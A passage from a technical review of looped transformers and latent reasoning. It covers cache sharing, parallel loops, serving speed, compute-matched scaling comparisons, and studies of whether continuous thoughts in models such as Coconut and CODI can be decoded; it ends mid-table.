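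A simpler design stores keys and values on the first loop and never updates them. In the small models of *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), this raised the loss by 0.012 to 0.026 and the perplexity by 1.2% to 2.6%. The cache shrank to the size of an unlooped model's. Training ran only 2% to 8% faster, because the later loops still did nearly all their other computation.

### Running the loops at the same time

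The Parallel Loop Transformer (PLT), which ByteDance researchers introduced in *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), reduces the delay as well as the cache. In an ordinary looped model, the second loop has to wait for the first loop to finish at the same position. PLT's second loop uses the first loop's output from the position before, which is already available:

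input to loop l at position i = eᵢ + h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵢ₋₁

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i and h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous loop one position earlier. No loop at position i depends on the output of another loop at that position, so the GPU can run them in parallel and read the weights once. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) stresses that two loops still take twice as many operations as one.

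PLT's later loops also attend to the keys and values from the first loop. They keep their own keys and values only for the latest 64 tokens, and a learned gate mixes the two sets. The researchers added these parts one at a time to a mixture-of-experts model that uses 680 million of its 13 billion parameters per token. The accuracy is an average over several benchmarks, and the GPU handled four requests at once.

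| Version | Accuracy | Time per token | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 34.7% | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Two loops in sequence | 39.7% | 9.4 ms | 560 MB |
| Two loops in parallel | 39.6% | 5.9 ms | 560 MB |
| Parallel, with a shared cache | 36.2% | 4.8 ms | 280 MB |
| Parallel, with a shared cache and 64-token window | 39.7% | 4.9 ms | 284 MB |
| The same with three loops | 40.8% | 5.0 ms | 287 MB |

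Sharing the cache removed most of the benefit of looping, and adding the short window restored it. Nanbeige's test may have been disappointing because it had no such window, as the lab's description doesn't mention one.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) also combines a shared first-loop cache with a short window, and reports that sharing improves quality in models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters. With five loops, its hybrid version had perplexity 1.12 to 1.82 lower than a standard transformer of the same size and used 76% to 79% less memory for the context. At least part of that reduction must come from the hybrid's other layers, which keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, because sharing only brings a looped model's cache back to about the size of an unlooped one's.

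*LT2* (2026) uses similar layers inside the loops. A version that kept a few ordinary attention layers generated text about five times as fast as a standard looped transformer and averaged 61.4% on its benchmarks, compared with 59.3% for the standard model. Two other methods do not change the architecture. In *FlashLoop*, Yang and Liu (2026) skip updates they found to be redundant, and report speedups of up to 1.64 times and caches up to six times smaller with no loss of accuracy. *LoopKV* (2026) compresses the stored values to four bits and selects which of them to read at full precision in each loop. This cuts the data read per token by 13% to 14% on top of the savings from its other compression.

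PLT's low delay depends on the GPU having spare arithmetic capacity. In the ByteDance tests, PLT took 4% longer than the unlooped model with 64 requests at once, so arithmetic never became the bottleneck. On a GPU already at its arithmetic limit, a second loop would add delay.

### Why two loops beat three in LoopCoder-v2

Extra loops add so little delay in PLT that a developer might expect to use many. *LoopCoder-v2* tested this by training four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from scratch, each on 18 trillion tokens. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects.

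| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 27.4% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 28.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 24.5% | 34.3% |

The paper attributes the fall to a gain that shrinks with each loop while the harm from PLT's shortcut stays the same. In this shortcut, each loop at a position starts from that position's own embedding and the previous loop's output for its neighbour, so a new token goes through the layers only once before the model predicts the next one. The researchers found that neighbouring hidden states were about the same distance apart at every loop. The second loop changed the model's predictions most, and later loops often reversed the direction of earlier updates.

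The measurements support this account only in part. In the four-loop model, predictions changed by 1.75 at the second loop, 1.32 at the third and 1.58 at the fourth, so the change did not collapse. The researchers attribute the last figure to the model preparing its output, not to further refinement. They also report that the cost exceeds the gain by 30 to 45 times, but this ratio has no clear meaning because they measure one as a distance between vectors and the other as a difference between probability distributions.

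The ByteDance model improved slightly with a third loop, so the best number of loops is not the same for every PLT. Models that loop in sequence, such as Ouro, don't have the offset, so LoopCoder-v2's results are weak evidence against using more loops in those models.

The two-loop model still benefited from written reasoning. A version trained to write out its steps scored 62.3% on LiveCodeBench, up from 35.4%. It uses extra compute for both the writing and the looping, since every written token goes through two loops.

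### Serving many users at once

Companies reduce the cost of reading weights by processing many users' tokens in one batch. The GPU reads the weights once and applies them to every token. Schwethelm and colleagues model the time for one loop as

t = δ + γB + αC

where B is the number of tokens in the batch and C is the total number of cached positions they attend to. The fixed cost δ covers reading the weights, γ is the cost of the arithmetic per token and α the cost of reading one cached position. With 128 tokens of context, δ was the largest part of Ouro's time for batches of up to about 140 tokens. With 8,192 tokens of context, this held only for batches of fewer than ten.

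A model that stops looping early on easy tokens breaks up these batches. Standard serving software treats a whole forward pass as one unit, so a token that stops after two loops has to wait for one that takes four. If the software removes the finished token instead, the batch shrinks, but the GPU still reads all the weights for the tokens that remain.

Continuous depth batching fills the places left by stopped tokens after each loop. In one run with 64 conversations, a single token stopped after its second loop. The scheduler added that conversation's next token to the following batch, where it went through its first loop alongside 63 tokens on their third. Another 29 tokens then stopped, so the next batch contained 29 tokens on their first loop, one on its second and 34 on their fourth. A batch can mix tokens on different loops because every loop uses the same weights.

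The scheduler also needs the list of tokens that will stop before it can prepare the next batch, and the GPU would sit idle during the wait. Schwethelm and colleagues trained Ouro's exit gate to make each decision one loop in advance, which did not reduce accuracy but means that every token goes through at least two loops.

The possible speedup depends on how many loops the model skips. If F is the arithmetic for one loop, F₀ the arithmetic outside the loops, R the maximum number of loops and d the average number used, then generation can speed up by at most

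S = (F₀ + R × F) / (F₀ + d × F)

Ouro stays accurate on GSM8K down to an average of about 2.5 loops out of four. It has almost no work outside the loops, so S is about 1.6. The prompt always goes through all four loops, which lowers the overall gain. If the prompt takes up a share α of the total time, the overall speedup is

1 / (α + (1 − α) / S)

In the tests, α ranged from 3.7% to 36%. With S at 1.6, those shares would allow speedups of 1.57 and 1.32.

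On a single H100, continuous depth batching produced 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as standard batching with Ouro, and 1.30 to 1.37 times as many with Huginn. For Ouro, this was 96% to 99% of the estimated maximum. Huginn gained less from refilling batches because half its layers lie outside the loop, and each new token has to go through them first.

Schwethelm and colleagues measured speed by replaying recorded stopping decisions and answer lengths, and they used the cache with a single overwritten entry for both models. The released Ouro scores close to zero on GSM8K with that cache, so its speed figures do not reflect a working setup of the released model. A usable Ouro would need separate entries or further training. Separate entries would take four times the memory and leave less room for large batches.

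The baseline in these tests is also a looped model, one that always runs every loop, so the results don't show how looping compares with not looping. You et al. made that comparison for TaH2 with a maximum of two passes.

| Model | Tokens per second, one request | Tokens per second, four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 202 | 508 |
| Two passes for every token | 90 | 230 |
| A second pass only where the decider asks for one | 144 | 376 |

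Skipping unneeded passes recovered about half of the lost speed, but the model was still more than a quarter slower than the unlooped one.

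## Comparisons at equal cost

A looped model does more computation per token than an unlooped model of the same size, so its developers have to show that looping uses the extra computation better than more layers or longer training would. Studies disagree about whether it does, largely because they hold different resources equal. Whether hidden steps can replace written ones is a separate question, since a looped model can also write out its reasoning.

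### How many new layers a loop replaces

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that each apply 20 layers to every token. The unlooped models store all 20. A model with four loops stores only eight: two opening layers, a core of four and two closing layers. At the same width, all the models do nearly the same arithmetic per token, but the looped ones have fewer parameters. The researchers fitted one formula to all the runs:

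L = E + A × (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss on unseen text and D is the number of training tokens. N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number inside the loop, and r is the loop count. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a layer helps compared with adding separate layers. If φ were 1, running a layer four times would be as good as having four separate layers, and if it were 0, the repeats would add nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

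For example, take an unlooped model whose 20 layers have 50 million parameters each, or one billion in total. The version with four loops stores eight of these layers, four of them in the loop. Its effective size, in millions of parameters, is

200 + 4^0.46 × 200 ≈ 580

It therefore predicts text about as well as an unlooped model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as the one with a billion.

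When Schwethelm and colleagues gave each design the best model size for its compute budget, the looped models had a higher loss at every budget. The gap was 0.03 to 0.06 with two loops and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. The gap remained in a test with about 20 times the compute, where the loss of a model with four loops was 0.061 higher.

The exponent depends on how the loops are built and trained. When the researchers sent the error signal back through only half the loops, as Parcae does, φ fell to 0.38 but the loss improved. Each loop contributed less, but the saved compute allowed about 30% more training text. Hyperconnections, which carry two copies of the hidden state between loops and learn how to mix them, raised φ to 0.65. Two-loop models with hyperconnections matched or beat the unlooped model at some budgets. However, the unlooped model didn't have hyperconnections, which might have improved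 it too.

### Giving back the lost parameters

*SMELT* (2026) tests looping without taking parameters away. Its models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has a large pool of small feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. Adding experts therefore increases the number of stored parameters with little extra computation per token. One of the matched pairs looks like this:

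| | Unlooped | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Layers stored | 12 | 12 |
| Layer applications per token | 12 | 18 |
| Width | 1,280 | 1,056 |
| Experts per layer | 192 | 288 |
| Training operations per token | 1.33 billion | 1.37 billion |
| Parameters, without embeddings | 3.87 billion | 3.89 billion |
| Loss on unseen text | 1.874 | 1.852 |

The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so each pass goes through 18 layers instead of 12. Computation grows roughly with depth times the square of the width, so making the looped model narrower offsets the extra depth. This product is 12 × 1,280², or 19.7 million, for the standard model and 18 × 1,056², or 20.1 million, for the looped one. Narrower layers hold fewer parameters, so the looped model has more experts to make up the difference. Changes to the attention heads keep the two models' KV cache sizes within 4% of each other.

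The advantage doesn't come just from the deeper, narrower shape. In a similar set of models with fewer experts, the loss was 1.954 with 18 separate layers, 1.945 with 12 separate layers, and 1.926 with the looped model. Three and four loops gave losses of 1.939 and 1.936, because each additional loop requires a narrower model. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small differences between loop counts may be due to chance.

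They then trained 16 matched pairs with up to 54 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law to each design. Let C be the training compute a design needs to reach a given loss. The saving is

1 − C(looped) / C(unlooped)

Looped models trained with 10²⁰ operations saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the compute that an unlooped design would need to match them, and those trained with 10²¹ saved 14.7% to 18.0%. An 18% saving means that the unlooped design needs 1.22 times as much compute. The estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8% to 28% around the 18% figure. The savings seem to grow with scale, but two of the three intervals for savings extrapolated to 10²² operations included zero.

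This comparison doesn't control for latency. The looped model runs 18 layers in sequence instead of 12, so it may answer more slowly even though it does no more arithmetic. It also loses the saving in weight memory that makes looping attractive on small devices.

### Loopie and equal training time

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, matched the time each training step takes. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, uses two billion of them per token, and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with an unlooped model based on a Qwen3 design, which has 30 billion parameters and uses three billion per token. They arrived at Loopie's size in three steps:

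1. Replace the 48 layers with 24 and run each one twice. The arithmetic stays the same, but the memory needed for intermediate results during training halves.
2. Use the free memory to process twice as many texts at once on each GPU, which makes training faster.
3. Enlarge the model until a training step takes as long as before. This gave 27 layers and a width of 2,304, up from 2,048.

Early in training, Loopie's average score on eight benchmarks was lower than the unlooped model's. It became higher after about 600 billion tokens and was still higher at 800 billion, when the comparison ended. The benchmarks test science, general knowledge, reading and common sense, and none is devoted to maths or coding.

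Equal time doesn't mean equal arithmetic here. By the researchers' rough count, Loopie does

(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

times as much work per token. With the arithmetic that the unlooped model used for 800 billion tokens, Loopie could have trained on only about 560 billion, and at that point it was still behind. Its win therefore depends on how much faster the larger batches run on a given GPU.

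Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because further loops brought much smaller gains. Nanbeige4.2-3B and LoopCoder-v2 also use two loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a training recipe for mixture-of-experts models with more than two loops.

### Ouro against larger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Ouro matches unlooped models with up to 12 billion parameters. The table shows percentage scores for the base models, before any training as reasoning models.

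| Benchmark | Ouro-2.6B, four loops | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 74.6 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 55.7 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| BBH (tasks needing several steps) | 80.5 | 77.7 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K | 81.6 | 83.1 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 62.3 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 78.7 | 84.8 | 46.3 |

Ouro beats Gemma3-12B on nine of the twelve benchmarks in the comparison and Qwen3-8B on six. Gao and colleagues object that a 2.6-billion-parameter model with four loops does about as much computation per token as an unlooped 10.4-billion-parameter model, and should be compared with models of that size. Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B are reasonable comparisons by that standard, and Ouro does well against them.

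Ouro-2.6B used less total training compute than Gemma3-12B or Qwen3-8B, because those models trained on more text. At about six operations per parameter for each token and loop, training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations for Ouro-2.6B, 9 × 10²³ for Gemma3-12B and 17 × 10²³ for Qwen3-8B. Ouro's scores therefore can't be explained simply by more training compute.

Ouro's training data may explain part of its results. The later stages of training concentrated on maths, code and worked solutions, and no unlooped model in the comparison trained on the same mixture. Some of the scores also look unreliable. Gemma3-1B gets 41.0% on MATH-500 but only 2.1% on GSM8K, which has much easier problems, so the test software may have missed correct answers.

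### Why these results are compatible

| Study | What it holds equal | How the looped model differs | Result for looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Compute and layer applications per token | Fewer parameters | Higher loss |
| *SMELT* | Compute per token, parameters and cache | Narrower, with more layer applications | Same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute |
| Gao and colleagues | Time per training step and amount of text | Fewer parameters and about 42% more arithmetic | Higher average score after 600 billion tokens |
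| Zhu, Wang and colleagues | None of these | Fewer parameters and different training data | Scores close to those of models with 8 to 12 billion parameters |

The formula from Schwethelm and colleagues helps reconcile the first two rows. If a model runs half of its parameters twice, its effective size is 0.5 + 2^0.46 × 0.5, or about 1.19 times its stored size. A looped model should therefore do better than an unlooped one with the same number of parameters, but if it has to give up layers to offset the loop's extra compute, it loses more than it gains from looping. The formula comes from models without experts, so it can predict only the direction of the result in *SMELT*.

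Two other studies, both cited in *SMELT*, fit this account. LoopMoE matched its baseline in both compute and parameters, and scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks at 3 billion parameters and on all nine at 9 billion. Lee and colleagues matched only compute, and their looped model had fewer parameters and a higher loss than an unlooped mixture of experts.

Many earlier studies matched only the number of parameters, which gives the looped model more compute. That comparison is sensible when memory is limited, as on a phone, but it doesn't show that looping uses compute well. In Mixture-of-Recursions, the number of parameters is an even worse measure of compute, because the router gives different tokens different numbers of passes.

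### Stored facts and multi-step problems

A looped model can store less knowledge than an unlooped model that does the same amount of computation, because it has fewer parameters to hold facts and running them again adds no storage. To measure this, Zhu, Wang and colleagues invented biographies for 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with five facts such as a birth date and an employer. They trained small models on the biographies, then used the probabilities the models gave to the correct facts to calculate how much information they had learned. The models stored about two bits per parameter, with or without loops. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters could hold 2.8 billion bits however often it loops. An unlooped model that does as much computation as four loops of that model would have 5.6 billion parameters and could hold 11.2 billion bits.

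In *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models memorize a sequence of 640,000 random numbers. They also found that repeating the layers hardly changed how much the models stored. Their measure is weaker because it records a model's confidence without checking whether its prediction is right.

Repeating layers helped the models solve maths problems that take 15 operations. A model with four layers solved 46.3%, and repeating the layers to an effective depth of 12 raised this to 62.1%. A model with 12 separate layers, which had three times the parameters and used similar computation, solved 61.2%. The test had only 500 problems, so the last two scores are effectively equal. One model did worse at an effective depth of 32 than at 16. All these models wrote out their solutions, so the loops were used alongside written reasoning rather than in place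 of it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues also tested arithmetic without written steps. In their problems, each operation comes before its numbers, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the result by 23. For example, "+ × 5 6 2" means 5 × 6 + 2 = 32, so the answer is 9. Every model in the table applies 12 layers per token.

| Design | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
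| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The models with the fewest parameters did best. The task requires few facts and applies the same rules at every step, which probably suits shared weights.

It is less clear how far this advantage extends to models trained on ordinary text. At equal compute, Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models were worse than a 24-layer model of one billion parameters at predicting text and answering factual questions from memory, but much better at simple reasoning exercises, such as looking up the value of a variable. Schwethelm and colleagues also found that looped models had less factual knowledge, but they did not find the reasoning advantage. On maths word problems and similar exercises,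 their models differed no more than repeated training runs of the same model did.

The knowledge penalty disappears when the looped model keeps its parameters. In *SMELT*, looping saved 14.9% of training compute on general-knowledge text and 20.4% on code. The largest looped models also scored higher than expected from their lower loss, by 1.9 points on symbolic problems and 0.1 points on tests of world knowledge.

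### Latent reasoning against written reasoning

Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained Ouro's reasoning models on written solutions. With four loops, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scores 76.4% on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult maths and science problems, and Qwen3-8B scores 75.3%. On the AIME 2025 competition, Ouro scores 50.3% and Qwen3-8B 66.7%. Because both models write out their reasoning, these scores don't show whether latent reasoning can replace written reasoning.

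The most direct comparisons train the same model on the same problems, once to write its steps and once to use continuous thoughts. The useful quantity is the share of writing's benefit that the latent method keeps:

share = (latent − direct answer) / (written − direct answer)

On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scores 38.3% when it answers directly, 71.5% with written equations and 65.0% with MUX. MUX therefore keeps 26.7 of the 33.2 points, or 80%. The same calculation for the other models in the comparison by Suleymanzade and colleagues gives:

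| Model | Points gained by writing | Share kept by CODI | Share kept by MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25.0 | 98% | 116% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.7 | 80% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2 | 68% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 67% | 89% |

CODI's near-tie with written reasoning on GPT-2 does not carry over to the larger models, where MUX keeps more of the benefit.

The written steps in these tests average just 25 tokens, and their style can change which method is more accurate. On Llama 3.2 1B, MUX beat written reasoning only when the written solutions were in full sentences. Writing the solutions as equations, which are less than half as long as the full sentences, improved accuracy more than latent reasoning did.

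Results are mixed on problems that need longer solutions. In tests by Yerram and colleagues, continuous thoughts scored far below written steps. Abstract Chain-of-Thought nearly matched written steps on MATH-500 with less than a tenth of the tokens, but stepwise removal, which adds no hidden steps, scored only about two points below Abstract Chain-of-Thought, so the model probably didn't need most of the written text. Results also depend on the length limit. Geometric Latent Reasoning clearly outperformed written reasoning under a limit of 512 steps, but this lead disappeared at 4,096.

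Current reasoning models write far more than these limits allow. In the TaH2 tests, answers to competition problems averaged about 28,000 tokens, over a thousand times as long as the written steps in the GSM8K comparisons. Ouro's reasoning models were trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and Loopie was trained for reasoning on sequences of at least 128,000 tokens. At CODI's compression ratio of 3.1, 28,000 tokens would become about 9,000 continuous thoughts. The continuous-thought methods compared here used no more than 24, and Geometric Latent Reasoning became less accurate at 80 to 100 latent steps.

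None of these studies makes the comparison that would settle the question. Researchers would need to train copies of one capable model on the same hard problems, with the same reinforcement learning and total training compute. One copy would write freely, another would be rewarded for writing briefly, and a third would reason in continuous thoughts. Looped versions of all three would show whether loops reduce the need for writing or only make each written token better. Researchers would then compare accuracy at several limits on computation and response time, using problems that need thousands of tokens even when the model writes concisely. Without the copy trained to write briefly, they couldn't tell whether a latent model uses fewer tokens because it reasons in its hidden states or because it leaves out text it never needed.

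## What hidden steps contain and whether they can be read

Researchers often study a hidden step by translating it into words. The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It always produces some words, whatever the state contains. When *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* used it on Huginn during arithmetic problems, the states from one layer were decoded as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse".

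People who call a hidden step readable may mean that a tool can decode it into sensible words, that it holds an intermediate result the model worked out, or that the model's answer depends on it. These claims need different tests. In the earlier ProsQA puzzle, Tom is a terpus and every terpus is a brimpus. Suppose a researcher decodes "brimpus" from a continuous thought. The model may have worked out that Tom is a brimpus, or the thought may only reflect a word in the prompt. The researcher can change the prompt so that a terpus is something else and check whether the decoded word changes to match. To test whether the answer depends on the thought, the researcher has to remove or alter the thought and keep the prompt the same.

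Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA puzzles and could read, from its latent thoughts, the categories that a puzzle's starting category leads to. But when they removed the thoughts, the share of puzzles the model solved fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%.

### Does Coconut search in parallel?

Hao and colleagues based their case for parallel search on such readouts. They interrupted Coconut after one or two thoughts, made it continue in text from the word "Every", and calculated the probability of each category name it might write next:

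p(name) = Πᵢ p(tokenᵢ | question, thoughts, "Every", earlier tokens of the name)

Suppose Tom's category leads to two others. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 after one thought, it seems to be keeping both branches open. Hao and colleagues saw that, after the next thought, the probability concentrated on branches that lead to the right answer. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. Zhu, Hao and colleagues later proved that continuous thoughts can in principle work this way.

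Aswal and colleagues repeated the measurement on two comparison models. The first went through Coconut's training stages with pause tokens, so it never fed a hidden state back, yet it showed the same pattern. The second was a Coconut model that did feed its hidden states back, but its training mixed in examples from other stages 30% of the time. Its pattern was reversed, with the probability of the next categories starting high and falling with depth. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule rather than the continuous thoughts. Most of the probability also went to categories on the way to the right answer, whereas a model that keeps several branches open should give weight to wrong ones too.

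The table shows accuracy with the thoughts or pause tokens in place and after their removal. All the models are based on GPT-2.

| Model | ProsQA, with → without | GSM8K, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |

On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI clearly depend on their latent thoughts, though Coconut's drop probably overstates how much. Without them, Coconut scores 7.7%, less than half of what GPT-2 scores when trained to answer directly, so removing the thoughts probably also lowers accuracy by giving the model an unfamiliar input. The mixed-stage model scores higher without latent thoughts, perhaps because its training included examples with every step written out. It may go back to writing the steps, which would explain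 why its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written steps.

A model might also use its thoughts when it has them and find another route when it doesn't. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question, then on a second question with a different answer. They repeated the second run with some hidden states copied from the first, and measured how far this restored the first run's output:

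recovery = 1 − (difference after copying / difference before copying)

Recovery is the percentage by which copying reduces the difference, so a reduction from 2.0 to 0.5 is a 75% recovery. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts gave almost no recovery, while copying the hidden states at the prompt positions gave a lot. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery for Coconut and CODI.

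Coconut's thoughts also hardly changed from one to the next on ProsQA. Copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any rule the researchers could fit, which is hard to reconcile with a search that reaches new categories at each step. However, when Aswal and colleagues amplified the thoughts along the directions that most affect the loss, answers changed more often than when they used random directions. They conclude that the influence of a thought is a matter of degree. But they amplified the thoughts by factors of up to 100, far outside normal operation, so this test shows that thoughts can affect the answer, not that they ordinarily help produce it.

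### Shortcuts around the thoughts

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such shortcuts depend on how closely training guides each thought. Coconut and CODI have no training targets for individual thoughts, while SIM-CoT has one for each written step. CoLaR trains each thought to match an average over consecutive tokens of the written solution (five in this test).

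On ProsQA, the accuracy of Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT hardly changed when Cui and colleagues reduced the number of thoughts to zero. CoLaR fell to about 50%, the score expected from guessing between two options. On GSM8K without thoughts, CoLaR scored close to zero, while CODI kept about 30% with Llama 3.2 1B. Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. CoLaR's results fit this conclusion, but SIM-CoT has a target for every step and was still about as accurate on ProsQA without thoughts.

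CODI's 30% is also weak evidence that it normally takes a shortcut. Llama 3.2 1B scores 30.9% when trained to answer directly, so CODI may be solving only the problems it can do in one pass. The thoughts still account for the rise from there to about 56%. CoLaR's score near zero shows that it can't answer even the easy problems without its usual input, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it reasons more in its thoughts than CODI does.

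The researchers also corrupted Coconut's latent thoughts with random noise more than 100 times as large as the original embeddings. With Llama, Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34% to about 20%. By comparison, the accuracy of a model with written steps fell to almost zero when they corrupted the last reasoning token before the answer.

Strong supervision also has a drawback. Cui and colleagues found that a thought can represent several candidates for the next step, but the model often drops some of them before exploring them properly. Training each thought to match one written step leaves even less room for alternatives.

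Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether continuous thoughts help when the training data is the same. Each model they trained could answer directly, write out its steps or use continuous thoughts. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, Coconut scored the same with continuous thoughts as with direct answers, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. This supports the earlier conclusion that the gains on these puzzles come mostly from training on written solutions.

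The thoughts also did little on GSM8K, changing accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with direct answers from the same model. Written steps were 3.5 to 29.3 points more accurate than thoughts. This is surprising, because separately trained models gained far more from their thoughts, and cutting those thoughts short changed the models' GSM8K answers in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests. Training one model on all three ways of answering at once may have made its direct answers better or its thoughts less useful.

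### Reading arithmetic from continuous thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning steps on GSM8K because it was the only task they tested where the separately trained models relied on their thoughts. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus. The correct steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they decoded the thoughts of a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the most likely tokens included 30, then 40, then 70.

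To test this on many problems, they took the ten most likely tokens at each thought and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct solution, in which each number had to appear before the result that uses it. In this Coconut model, they found a solution for 65% of correct answers, or 93% when they also accepted numbers from the question. For the other three models, CODI on GPT-2 and both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, they found solutions for 65% to 71% of correct answers with numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% without them. These three models seem to store intermediate results and look up the other numbers in the question.

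Ten tokens at every position might match almost any solution by chance, so the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found the best of five such solutions only 2% to 8% of the time. When the models answered incorrectly, the correct solution was still present in 24% to 36% of cases, but the thoughts encoded a wrong one more strongly.

This search requires knowing the solution in advance, which an overseer often won't. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method:

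1. Take the most likely whole number at a thought as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could produce it from earlier results, numbers at the previous position and numbers in the question.
3. Change one of the numbers in the question and check whether the decoded result changes as the proposed calculation predicts. Do this three times for each step.
4. Link the confirmed steps into a solution that ends at the model's answer.

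In the problem about Carmen, changing eight sudokus to nine should change the decoded value from 40 to 45. On 460 suitable problems, the researchers found a confirmed solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for its incorrect answers. With Coconut on Llama, the share of confirmed solutions was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

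A confirmed solution is evidence that the answer is right, but not a guarantee. Suppose a model gets 100 of 300 problems right, and the method finds a solution for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It will find 90 solutions behind right answers and 60 behind wrong ones, so finding one raises the chance that the answer is right from 33% to 60%.

The checks also change the question rather than the thought. They show that the decoded number follows the calculation, which is good evidence that the thought holds an intermediate result. But the answer might still come from a parallel calculation elsewhere in the model, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish a causal role. Aswal and colleagues give another reason for caution. On GSM8K, the pause-token positions contained more of the correct intermediate results than CODI's thoughts did, but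 the pause-token model was 15 points less accurate.

Training can make thoughts easier to decode. Suleymanzade and colleagues designed MUX's targets so that each one fully determines the written step it represents. They prove that this keeps the thoughts informative if the model matches its targets. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the answer depends on the thoughts, since a model can learn to encode the step in its thought and still compute the answer without using it.

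Most of these models learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so it isn't surprising that their hidden steps resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the same tools may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning from ordinary text, as Huginn did.

### Each loop as a possible last loop

Huginn's training gives a different reason to expect readable states. Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so the state after loop 20 was sometimes the last one, and the closing layers had to turn it into a prediction. A researcher can therefore send that state through the closing layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In a model that always runs 32 loops and learns only from the final prediction, the state after loop 20 can take any form that helps loop 21. Ouro's training applies a prediction loss after every loop, so it explicitly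 trains each state to produce a prediction.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used the logit lens, which skips Huginn's closing layers, to measure how often the top token at intermediate points matched the word the model went on to write. When Huginn ran 16 loops, the two matched at 15% to 25% of positions from the fourth loop to the last. For Ouro, they matched at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of loops but only 1% to 7% in the middle of them. For Qwen3.6-27B, which has no loops, they matched at no more than 9% of positions in the middle layers.

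Wang and Reid consider it plausible that Huginn's states stay readable across loops because the loop count varied during training, but this may not be the whole explanation. According to Prairie and colleagues, Huginn never trained with fewer than nine loops, so no training prediction came directly from loops four to eight. The states from those loops may be readable because all the loops share the same weights.

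A readout of this kind shows the model's current choice of next word, and that choice can stay the same while the computation behind it continues. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, studied this in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B on multiple-choice questions. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Middle loop | Last loop | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
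| A | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | +5 |

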